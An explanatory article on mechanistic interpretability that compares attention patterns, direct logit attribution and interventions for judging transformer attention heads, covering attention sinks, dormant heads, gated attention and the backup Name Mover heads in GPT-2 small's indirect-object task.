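# When attention patterns, direct attribution and interventions disagree about an attention head

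## What attention patterns, direct attribution and interventions each measure

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Transformers contain attention heads, small units that carry information from one place in a text to another. Even GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test case, has 144 of them. A large part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals how it arrives at its outputs, is finding out what individual heads do.

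Researchers evaluate an attention head in three ways. They look at which earlier words it takes information from, calculate how much its output directly changes the score of the right answer, and alter or remove the head to see how the answer changes. The results often disagree. One head may attend to exactly the right word but contribute almost nothing to the score, while another contributes a lot but can be removed with little effect on the answer. These disagreements need not be mistakes, but explaining them requires first describing the computation inside the model that produces each measurement.

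### Tokens, the residual stream and the attention head

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The model's layers then update these vectors in turn. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Each head and each MLP reads the vector at a position and adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. A component's output stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it.

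After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

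Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. For the position it is working on, a head computes a query vector. For that position and every earlier one it computes a key vector and a value vector. The match between the query and each key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then takes the average of the value vectors with these weights and maps the result back into the residual stream. Write xⱼ for the (normalised) residual stream at position j, W_V and W_O for the matrices that produce values and outputs, and aᵢⱼ for the weight that position i gives to position j. Then:

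output of the head at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ṽⱼ, where ṽⱼ = W_O W_V xⱼ

*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) calls ṽⱼ the projected value vector, meaning what the head would write if it gave position j all of its attention. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) use this interpretation to find heads that map "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1" to "2". They feed a head a single token, with all of its attention on that token, and see which token's logit the head's output raises most.

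Elhage and colleagues gave the two halves of the formula the names now used in the field. The QK circuit (queries and keys) determines where the head attends, and therefore the weights aᵢⱼ. The OV circuit (values and outputs) determines what the head writes given where it attends, and therefore the vectors ṽⱼ. To show that the two are separable, they imagine running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In the small models they studied, which have no MLPs, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens if normalisation is ignored. A head need not give its largest weight to the token whose projected value vector contributes most to the answer. A successor head is a mild case, since it reads "Monday" and writes "Tuesday".

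### Indirect object identification

Whether a head matters depends on the task, and much of the evidence on individual heads comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, which has to continue an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object (IO), rather than "John", the subject (S). A simple procedure solves the task by collecting the names in the sentence, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. The paper's sentences come from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects, all one token long so that positions line up across examples.

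Their main metric is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and gives the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the correct name is only 49%, because the model also gives weight to continuations that are neither name. The logit difference ignores those continuations and anything that raises both names' logits equally, which suits a task about choosing between two names. But it depends on the wrong answer chosen for comparison, so a head that raises names in general scores zero, even if it contributes a lot to the model outputting a name at all.

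Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads, which they label by layer and number, both counted from zero. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

### The attention pattern

An attention pattern is the table of weights aᵢⱼ, with one row for each position that the head writes to. For IOI, the most important row is usually the one for the final token, "to", because the model predicts the next word there. A weight of 0.6 on "Mary" in that row shows where the head takes its information from on this sentence. Measuring the pattern takes little extra computation, since the model computes the weights anyway, and doesn't require choosing a right and a wrong answer.

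The attention pattern leaves out everything in the OV circuit. Cunningham and Cirone point out that a term's contribution to a weighted sum of vectors depends on its weight, its length and its direction relative to the other terms. A large weight on a very short vector adds little, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Because softmax makes the weights sum to one, a head with nothing useful to read must still attend to some token, often the first, which then serves as an attention sink.

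Cunningham and Cirone also tested how much the omission matters. In four language models of seven to eight billion parameters, they removed the tokens that each of four measures ranked as most or least important, and compared how much the model's predictions worsened. Raw attention weights were the least accurate measure. Accounting for the length of the value vectors improved the rankings, and accounting for their direction improved them further. They excluded sink tokens from the removal test, so sinks alone do not explain the result.

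A head attends to positions, and a position holds information about more than its own token. By the middle layers, other heads have added information about the rest of the sentence to the residual stream at "John", and Elhage and colleagues think that the stream often reserves space for information about other tokens. A large weight on "John" therefore does not establish that the head is reading the name. It may be reading something that an earlier head wrote there, such as the fact that the name has occurred before.

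### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) takes the OV circuit into account. It exploits the fact that the final residual stream is a sum. If the vector that the model unembeds is a sum of component outputs, then each logit is a sum of component contributions, and a researcher can read them off one at a time. Write o for a head's output at the final position, u(Mary) and u(John) for the two names' vectors in the unembedding matrix, and σ for the factor by which the final normalisation divides. The head's direct contribution to the logit difference is:

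DLA = (u(Mary) − u(John)) · o / σ

The dot product is large when the head writes in the direction that separates "Mary" from "John", zero when it writes at right angles to that direction, and negative when it favours "John". And because o is itself a sum over tokens, the same number splits further, into one share for each position the head reads from:

share of position j = aⱼ (u(Mary) − u(John)) · ṽⱼ / σ

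Here the attention weight is one of two factors that are multiplied together. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) ranks heads by this product, using the logit of the right answer instead of a difference, and illustrates the method with two heads. The answer to a question is "Yuki", and both heads read from "Eiffel Tower" in the relevant passage. The first head gives it a weight of 0.30, but its output is at right angles to the direction of "Yuki" and contributes almost nothing. The second gives it a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3, so ranking the two by attention would put the wrong one first.

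DLA rests on an approximation and an assumption. The approximation concerns σ, which depends on the whole residual stream. Removing one head changes σ slightly, and with it every other component's share, so the logits are not strictly a plain sum. The usual remedy is to hold σ at its value from the normal run, which makes each layer's effect on the logits linear. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) do this in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of whole layers. Other researchers leave the normalisation out altogether. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does so when it decomposes the logits by layer, head and source position. Wang and colleagues omitted the scaling when they plotted head outputs against the names' directions, because their attempts to approximate it were complicated and led to similar plots. Leaving it out does little harm when ranking heads on a single prompt,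 since they all share the same σ. But the numbers are no longer in logits, and researchers cannot safely compare them between prompts.

A more serious problem is that treating a head's DLA as its importance assumes that the head's output survives to the end and that no other component uses it. Later components can cancel the output, which researchers call erasure, and DLA then overstates the head's effect. They can also read the output and act on it, in which case DLA understates the head's effect, perhaps badly. The sum is still correct in both cases, but it contains the head's term alongside another component's term that exists only because of it. The assumption is safest near the output layer, where few later components remain to cancel or use what the head wrote. Gema and colleagues raise the possibility that the assumption biases their method towards late layers, though their checks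 on some of the models suggest that the concentration they found there is real.

### Interventions

An intervention changes the head and lets the model run. The simplest kind is ablation, in which a researcher replaces the head's output o with some substitute r and compares the logit difference before and after:

cost of ablation = LD(normal run) − LD(run with o replaced by r)

Three substitutes are common.

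- In zero ablation, r is a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may have come to rely on the head's average output as a constant, and its sudden absence disturbs them for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. They found the results noisy.
- In mean ablation, r is the head's average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes the information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant.
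- In resample ablation, r is the head's output on some other input. A single substitute of this kind can be unrepresentative, so McGrath and colleagues used patches from 15 alternative prompts for their ablations, and they still report large differences from one patch to the next.

In mean ablation, the choice of reference set determines what information the intervention removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that use the IOI templates but contain three unrelated random names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats in these sentences, and no answer is correct. In every IOI sentence a name occurs twice, so averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved that fact, which the model needs to solve the task. They also took the averages within each template, so that the word at a given position always has the same grammatical role.

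The same ablation label can refer to different operations. Gema and colleagues use "mean ablation" for replacing the head's query vector with an average query, so the head attends in a generic way while its values still come from the actual text. This can reduce performance by a different amount than replacing the head's output, just as zero and mean ablation can differ in their effects.

Activation patching also runs the model on one input and inserts an activation recorded on another, but the researcher chooses the second input to differ from the first in a specific way. For example, the second input might be the same IOI sentence with the first two names swapped. If inserting a head's output from that sentence changes the logit difference, the head's output must depend on the order of the names. Resample ablation is the special case in which the second input is an arbitrary prompt and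 the aim is only to remove information.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

All of these interventions, as described so far, let every later component respond to the change. What they measure is the total effect. McGrath and colleagues borrow the distinction between total, direct and indirect effects from the theory of causal inference, and their definitions carry over from layers to heads. Let Y be the logit difference:

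total effect = Y(head changed, everything later responds) − Y(normal run)

direct effect = Y(head changed, everything else held at its normal value) − Y(normal run)

indirect effect = Y(head normal, later components at their ablation values) − Y(normal run)

These definitions subtract the normal run, so a harmful ablation has a negative effect. If σ stays fixed, Y is a sum of component contributions, and the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect.

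McGrath and colleagues prove that projecting a component's output onto the unembedding, with σ held fixed, gives the component's direct effect. For zero ablation, the projection equals the direct effect except for sign. For resample ablation, there is also a small remainder, which is whatever the substitute contributes to the answer. DLA therefore estimates the direct effect, while ablation estimates the total effect, and the indirect effect is the difference between the two. The definitions also imply that a head writing at any position other than the last has no direct effect on the answer, because its output can reach the answer only through another head.

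Path patching measures single routes. Wang and colleagues introduced it for IOI, and it takes two inputs, the original sentence and its counterpart with three random names. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and record every head's output.
2. Run the original again with the chosen head's output taken from the counterpart. Freeze all other heads at their original outputs, and let the MLPs and normalisation recompute.
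3. Record what now arrives at a chosen receiver, for instance the queries of one later head, or the final residual stream.
4. Run the original a last time with only the receiver's input replaced, and let everything after it respond.

The change in logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences, measures how much the route from the chosen head to the receiver matters. When the receiver is the final residual stream, this change is the head's direct effect on the logits, in a wider sense than McGrath and colleagues use. Path patching recomputes the MLPs, so a "direct" route may pass through them, whereas McGrath and colleagues' stricter definition holds them fixed. The two direct effects will differ if the head's output strongly affects later MLPs.

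### How heads act through other heads

Much of an indirect effect runs through later heads. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways a later head can use an earlier head's output, which they call composition. In Q-composition, the earlier output goes into the later head's queries and changes which keys they match. In K-composition, it goes into the keys and changes which positions match the queries. Both alter the later head's attention pattern. In V-composition, it goes into the values, so the later head attends to the same positions but moves different information. Elhage and colleagues suggest treating two heads linked by V-composition as a single "virtual" head that performs both movements of information in sequence.

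Induction heads are the standard example of K-composition. They continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they raise the logit of B when A appears again. They depend on an earlier head that attends from each token to the one before it and writes that previous token's identity at the current position, so the position of B contains the information that A came before. The induction head matches the current A against this information and copies B. The earlier head's attention pattern is unremarkable, and its output at B's position has no direct effect on the later prediction, yet this mechanism fails without it.

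Path patching can tell the three kinds of composition apart, because the receiver can be a later head's queries, its keys or its values.

### One head, three readings

An invented example shows how the measurements can disagree. A head attends from the final position to two tokens, A with weight 0.9 and B with weight 0.1. With an attention weight of 1, A would add 0.1 to the logit difference and B would add 5. The head therefore adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from A and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 from B, for a total of 0.59. A later head reads this output and cancels 80% of it, or 0.472.

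If a researcher zero-ablates the first head, its contribution of 0.59 disappears. But the later head then has nothing to cancel, so its contribution of −0.472 disappears too, and the logit difference falls by only 0.118.

| Measurement | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Which token does the head read from most? | A, with weight 0.9 |
| DLA | How far does its output push the logit difference directly? | 0.59, of which 0.5 comes from B |
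| Zero ablation | How much does the logit difference fall without the head, once later components have responded? | 0.118 |

The attention pattern suggests that the head is about A. DLA suggests that it is about B and has a large effect, while ablation suggests that it hardly matters. If the total logit difference were the size of GPT-2 small's on IOI, the direct effect would be roughly 17% of it and the ablation effect roughly 3%. All three results are correct, and further measurements confirm them. Replacing A with an irrelevant token that contributes nothing, with the attention weights held fixed, reduces the head's direct effect by only 0.09. Ablating the head while holding the later head at its normal output lowers the logit difference by the full 0.59. This ablation differs from the original one only in that the later head can't respond, so the later head's response explains why DLA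 and ablation disagree.

The three measurements sometimes fit together. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies all of them to heads in a model that places digits in the cells of a grid. An attention map shows that one head reads from the digits already placed in certain columns, and DLA shows that it lowers the logits of digits present there and raises those of absent digits. Mean ablation then measures how much the logits of illegal placements change without such heads. The measurements are easy to reconcile for a head like this because most of its effect on the output is direct.

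Direct and total effects may agree less often in larger language models than one would hope. McGrath and colleagues compared the two for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They expected the total effect, measured by ablation, to be larger, since removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger, and outside the late layers the two measures were largely unrelated.

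## Heads that attend to the first token and write little

Many heads in large language models give most of their attention to the first token of a text, regardless of what follows it. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 71% of the attention on average, but Cunningham and Cirone calculate that it supplies only 14% of what the attention layers write. They list the same figures for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, so one entry may be a copying error. But the smallest Llama model they tested has a similar gap, with 63% of the attention and 24% of the output.

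The first token is usually a marker that opens every text and has no content, which makes it a suitable attention sink. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, but the head can still write almost nothing by putting most of its weight on a token with a very short value vector. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.95 to a token whose projected value vector has length 0.1, and spreads the other 0.05 over tokens with vectors of length 1. Its output has length at most 0.145, about a seventh of what it would write if it attended fully to one ordinary token.

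Conversely, if a head gives nearly all its attention to one token and writes little, that token's value vector must be short. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove that if the token gets at least 1 − ε of the weight and the head's output is no longer than δ, the token's value vector can be no longer than (δ + εV)/(1 − ε), where V is the length of the longest value vector. For example, if the token gets 90% of the weight and the output's length is at most 5% of V, the length of the token's value vector is at most a sixth of V. When attention is less concentrated, a head can also write little because the contributions of several tokens cancel.

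For a head like this, the attention pattern is the misleading measurement. DLA will be small because the head's output vector has a small norm, and ablation will usually have little effect because there is little to remove.

### The separator token in BERT

Researchers found this pattern in BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions and predicts hidden words. BERT's input contains separator tokens, which mark where one passage ends. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran the model on 1,000 Wikipedia segments and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separators. Most segments were 128 tokens long with two separators each, so attention spread evenly across all tokens would have given the separators about 1/64 of the total.

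Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to the separators in BERT is a "no-op", a step that does nothing, for cases where a head's function does not apply. They based this on the behaviour of specialised heads. In one head, the object of a verb attends to that verb, and the head picks out the right verb 86.8% of the time. Words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator in this head. Clark and colleagues also considered whether BERT uses the separators to collect information about the whole passage for other heads to read. If it did, attention from the separators should spread broadly over the text, but more than 90% of it went to the two separators.

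Clark and colleagues supported this with gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's prediction error. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to the separators were very small. But a gradient describes only small changes, and they had not measured what the heads wrote when they attended to a separator.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured it. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the corresponding projected value vector, αᵢⱼ‖ṽⱼ‖, and applied this to 992 Wikipedia sequences. By this measure, the separators, the opening token and the punctuation marks contributed little, despite their large weights. Weight and length tended to offset each other for exactly these tokens:

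| Token | Rank correlation between attention weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Opening token | −0.34 |
| Comma and full stop | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

Rarer words also had longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, while frequency rank and attention weight were almost unrelated (0.06). BERT reduces the contribution of common words mainly through the values, which an attention map does not show. Kobayashi and colleagues took their results as support for the no-op interpretation, but their measure ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other both score highly.

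### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Cirone add direction. Their derivation starts from a head's output as a weighted sum, o = Σⱼ aⱼṽⱼ. Taking the dot product of both sides with o and dividing by ‖o‖² gives:

1 = Σⱼ aⱼ (o · ṽⱼ) / ‖o‖²

Each term in this sum is the contribution weight of one token. Writing the dot product as the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors separates it into three factors:

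cⱼ = aⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, ṽⱼ)

A token's contribution weight is the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output o, and the alignment of that vector with o. Contribution weights sum to one, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. A token with a negative contribution weight reduces the output's length along its final direction. The same formula works for a whole layer if o is the sum of all the heads' outputs, and the weights then sum to one across all heads and tokens. Cunningham and Cirone use the layer version in most of their experiments.

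A contribution weight measures how far a token's vector aⱼṽⱼ points along the output, while the token's share of DLA measures how far the same vector points from "John" towards "Mary". A token can therefore supply most of what a layer writes yet have no direct effect on the choice between the two names.

To find out how much each factor matters, Cunningham and Cirone tried to predict Llama-3.1-8B's contribution weights from one factor alone or from the product of two. The table gives the proportion of variance each prediction explained on a dataset of educational web pages.

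| Predictor | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Alignment | 0.036 | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention × length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention × alignment | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length × alignment | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Attention explains almost none of the variance over all tokens because the first token gets very large weights but contributes little. Without the first token, attention explains nearly half of the variance, and attention times alignment explains most of it. For the first token, the geometry of its value vector matters far more than how much attention it gets. Results on a set of school mathematics problems were almost the same.

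These figures describe how the factors vary and are not evidence about causes. The product of all three factors would explain all the variation in contribution weights, because Cunningham and Cirone define a contribution weight as that product. Alignment also depends on attention, since a token with a large attention weight pulls the output towards its own value vector. The regressions do show that researchers miss a lot when they read only the attention weights, and that they miss the most at the first token.

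### What the token-removal tests leave out

Contribution weights ranked tokens more accurately than the other measures in the removal tests described earlier. Cunningham and Cirone removed a token by setting its projected value vectors to zero at each layer. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse.

In the main test, Cunningham and Cirone protected every token whose vector had a cosine above 0.95 with that of the first token. They reasoned that sinks carry no meaning, but that deleting them does disproportionate damage and would distort the comparison. In an appendix, they report results without this protection. Removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. Removing those with the highest contribution weights caused a much smoother decline, because that ranking places the sinks lower. They conclude that ranking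 tokens by attention wrongly makes sinks appear the most important.

But the collapse also shows that the models need whatever the sinks contribute. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B is a clearer example. It has several sinks, and most of the measures ranked some of them as unimportant. Its performance dropped early when the researchers removed the tokens ranked as unimportant. A small contribution to a layer's output can therefore greatly affect the model's predictions. Contribution weights cannot show this because they leave out what later layers do with that output. The tests also rank tokens by their average contribution to all later positions, so they are weak evidence of what a particular head does at the position where the model gives its answer.

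### Many small weights can add up to a large write

If a short value vector can make a large weight unimportant, aligned value vectors can make many small weights important. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to the first token and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over 100 ordinary tokens, so that each gets 0.003. Their value vectors all have length 1. If the vectors are at right angles to one another, their weighted sum has length 0.3 × √(1/100) = 0.03. But if each pair has a cosine of 0.2, the length is:

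0.3 × √(0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 0.137

That is more than four times as long, and equals what the head would write if it gave a single token a weight of 0.137. If the first token's value vector has length 0.15, its term has length 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105, so the 100 tokens that are barely visible on the attention map together contribute more to the head's output than the first token does, although removing any one of them would change very little.

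The cosine of 0.2 is roughly the average that Cunningham and Cirone found between ordinary tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) examined five models in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* and found typical cosines of about 0.1 in the Llama and Mistral models and 0.4 in Google's Gemma models. With a cosine of 0.4, the same 100 tokens would write a vector of length 0.19.

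Mudarisov and colleagues also sorted heads by which position most often makes the largest contribution, measured as weight times vector length. In Llama-2-7B, that position was neither the first token nor the current one for around 70% of heads. Mudarisov and colleagues describe these heads as diffuse, but the category would also include a head that reads one relevant word from a different position each time. To establish that a head's write comes from many small weights, a researcher has to add up the contributions, for instance by sorting the position shares of DLA and counting how many tokens it takes to reach most of the total. When the vectors share a direction, the sum may also be nearly the same for every text, in which case even a large write carries little information about the input.

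### Whether a sink does nothing

Llama-3.1-8B depends on the first token's small value vector, so attending to that token is not a pure no-op. Cunningham and Cirone shrank the vector in layers 2 to 30, where the attention sinks occur, and ran the model on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank.

They attribute this to the direction of the first token's value vector, which has an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of the other tokens and so points slightly against them. Mudarisov and colleagues found the same in all five of their models, with typical cosines between −0.1 and −0.2. The vector was also short, at 0.05 to 0.30 times the typical length. They describe the effect as a learned subtraction along the direction that the other tokens share, rather than a pure no-op.

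Cunningham and Cirone propose that the subtraction cancels drift accumulated from many small weights. When they set the sink's value vector to zero, the outputs of heads that write little moved into the range of directions typical of ordinary tokens. Before that, the outputs had been at right angles to those directions or slightly opposed to them.

Their other argument concerns the length of the output. If a sink worked only by being short, one might expect a head to write least when the sink has all of the attention. They found that the output is shortest when the sink's share is well below one. Their model of this is:

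‖o‖² ≈ a²s² + 2a(1 − a)γ + (1 − a)²κ²

Here a is the sink's share of attention, s is the length of its value vector, κ is the length of the other tokens' average value vector, and γ is the dot product of those two vectors. In the example above, if the cosine between the sink's value vector and each ordinary token's value vector is −0.2, the output has length 0.131 when the sink's share is 0.7, falls to 0.114 at 0.82, and rises to 0.15 at 1.

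This result is weaker evidence for active opposition than it seems. The formula still puts the minimum below one when the sink is at right angles to the other tokens' average (γ = 0). In the example, the minimum moves to 0.90 and the dip is shallower. The opposed vector also doesn't make the output as short as possible. At a share of 0.82, the output has length 0.114, but it would have length 0.082 if the sink's vector were zero. The opposed vector does reduce the part of the output along the ordinary tokens' shared direction, from 0.082 to 0.029. The case for a subtraction rests on this reduction, and the minimum adds little to it.

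The result of the perplexity test also has more than one explanation. In a model that reads from left to right, the first position can attend only to itself. If every text opens with the same marker, the marker's value vector is therefore the same on every input, and only the weight on it changes. Shrinking that vector reduces both the variation in the sink's term (the weight times the vector) and its average, which later layers may treat as a constant. Zero-ablating a head has the same weakness. Replacing the sink's term with its average over many texts would separate the two explanations, because it would remove only the variation.

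Experiments on vision transformers, which process images as a sequence of patches, suggest that the answer differs between sinks. Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks with value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and another with normal-length vectors that write almost the same thing at every position. The two groups look alike on an attention map, but setting the value vectors to zero barely changed the final representations for the first group and changed them substantially for the second. In the second group, replacing a sink's value vector with the sink's vector from another image did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's vector, so most of what these sinks write does not depend on the image. Llama's sinks have short vectors like the first group, but removing them affects the model, as in the second. The results for images may not carry over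 to text.

### Dormant heads

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, explain sinks by how a head behaves on different inputs. They call a head active when it adds a lot to the residual stream and dormant when it attends to a sink and adds very little. One head in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. A researcher who ablated it only on Wikipedia text would probably conclude that it does nothing.

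One study examined how a head comes to attend to the first token and write little, using a one-layer model with a single head and an artificial task. Most tokens in the task are drawn with fixed probabilities that depend only on the token before them. But after any of three trigger tokens, the model has to repeat the token that preceded the trigger. The trained head attended to the preceding token on triggers and to the first token everywhere else. Removing the attention layer ruined the copying but left the other predictions unaffected, because the MLP handles those.

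Guo and colleagues argue that growing attention to the first token and the shrinking of its value vector reinforce each other during training. When the value vector is small, a head with nothing to add does the least harm by attending to the first token, so training raises that token's attention score. As the token receives more attention, its contribution does more harm, so training shrinks the value vector further. Guo and colleagues saw the same development when OLMo, an open language model with seven billion parameters, was trained. In the artificial task, replacing softmax with a function that allows all weights to be zero prevented both effects.

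Cunningham and Cirone present their findings as a challenge to the idea that sinks are passive, but the two accounts are easier to reconcile than this suggests. Guo and colleagues solve a simplified version of their model in which, before normalisation, the first token has weight eᵃ and every other token has weight 1. Let S be the sum of the other tokens' value vectors. The loss is at its minimum when the first token's value vector equals a constant vector c minus e⁻ᵃS. The total before normalisation is then:

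eᵃ(c − e⁻ᵃS) + S = eᵃc

The first token's vector exactly cancels the other tokens' contributions, leaving only an equal increase in all logits, which doesn't change the probabilities. The head as a whole therefore does nothing, but setting that vector to zero would bring the other tokens' contributions back. So a head can be dormant even though its sink is not a no-op, at least in this simplified setting, where the mix of earlier tokens is fixed. In real text, S changes from position to position, and a fixed vector can cancel only the typical value of S.

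### Removing sinks with gates

If sinks exist because a head has no other way to switch off its output, providing one should eliminate them. Gated attention does this by multiplying a head's output by learned values between 0 and 1. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) compares several kinds of gate. Gates computed from the current token's representation nearly or entirely eliminated sinks, with little effect on perplexity, while gates that do not depend on that representation did not. This supports the view that a sink works as a makeshift gate whose setting depends on the input.

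OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a simpler remedy. Each head has a learned "sink logit", an extra score in the softmax that belongs to no token, so weight that goes there adds nothing to the output (*Abstention and Noise Filtering*, 2026). Sinks also need not be on the first token. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) that the sink moves between passes in diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words over several passes. In one such model, the value vectors of sinks had an average length of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for other tokens.

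The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) considers the success of gates strong causal support for the no-op theory. This success is good evidence about why sinks form, but weaker evidence about what they do in models without gates, where training may have given the sink's vector further uses. Gates can also change the sinks that remain. In the vision models of Fesser and colleagues, gating reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to none but increased sinks that write the same vector everywhere from 0.09 to 3.80.

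How much gating reduces first-token attention also depends on model size and training. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a result in which gating reduced first-token attention more than ninefold at 15 billion parameters. In the paper's own small models, which had not learned to close their gates, the average fell only from 0.316 to 0.261. That drop is much smaller than the spread among ungated models that differed only in their random starting point, which ranged from 0.089 to 0.455. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes the mechanism by which gates suppress sinks as unclear.

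Attention maps are easier to read in a gated model without sinks, but they can mislead in a new way. With one gate per head, the gate multiplies each position's contribution to DLA, so a head whose gate is nearly closed can give the right token a weight of 0.9 and still write almost nothing.

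## Heads whose removal barely changes the answer because others take over

An attention head can attend to the right token and write strongly in the direction of the answer, yet removing it can make little difference. The best-known examples are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues call Name Mover Heads because they copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. For these heads, the attention pattern and the direct effect agree, but ablation is misleading.

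### Three heads that copy the right name

Wang and colleagues identified the three Name Movers by path patching each head's direct route to the logits. Patching these three reduced the logit difference most. At the final token, they give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59, because earlier heads reduce their attention to the subject. Over 500 examples, the more a Name Mover attended to a name, the further its output tended to point along that name's unembedding vector (correlation above 0.81), which raises the name's logit.

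To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and calculated what each head would write if it attended only there. They counted how often that output placed the name among the five tokens with the highest logits. This copy score was above 95% for all three Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

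They then mean-ablated all three heads at once to check whether they had missed other heads with the same function. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which would take the average from 3.56 to about 3.4.

### The Backup Name Mover Heads

Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with the Name Movers ablated, to see which heads now produced the answer. Heads that had previously raised the logit difference only slightly became the main contributors. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 normally lower the correct name's logit, but after the ablation 11.10 lowered it less and 10.7 raised it. Head 10.7 is a copy-suppression head, so part of the compensation comes from its having less to suppress. Wang and colleagues used the name Backup Name Mover Heads for the eight heads whose direct effect now exceeded 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary, and that had no other role in their account.

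In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured how strongly later heads respond to the Name Movers. They gradually replaced the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 with those from the same sentence with the two names swapped. Halfway through, the two heads no longer favour either name. The table gives Wang and colleagues' descriptions of the eight heads and Ahmad and colleagues' estimates of how much each head's contribution to the logit difference rises by that halfway point.

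| Head | Behaviour in the unaltered model | Rise in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Attends to the correct name and copies it | Cannot respond |
| 10.1 | Attends to the correct name and copies it | 0.004 |
| 10.6 | Attends to the correct name and copies it | 0.012 |
| 10.10 | Attends to the correct name and copies it | 0.018 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | 0.084 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | 0.018 |
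| 11.2 | Attends more to the subject and copies it | 0.127 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the subject's second mention and writes against it | Cannot respond |

Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend to the right token but contribute little in the unaltered model, so a researcher who judged them by their attention patterns would overrate them. After the Name Movers are knocked out, these heads have some of the largest direct effects, but the table suggests that some of them moved up the ranking mainly because the Name Movers were no longer in it.

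Ablating 9.6 and 9.9 cannot have changed heads 9.0 and 9.7, because heads in the same layer work in parallel on the same residual stream. If the measured effects of 9.0 and 9.7 grew, the cause must be later MLPs or the final normalisation, which path patching recomputes. The rises for 10.1 and 10.6 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Backup Heads that responded most were 11.2 and 10.2, which normally attend to the subject at least as much as to the correct name.

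The two experiments differ because Ahmad and colleagues left head 10.0 intact and swapped outputs instead of averaging them. When they fitted the data with a different reference run, all the heads they tested in layers 10 and 11 responded measurably. So the heads that resemble Name Movers may respond a little, but heads labelled "backup" change by very different amounts.

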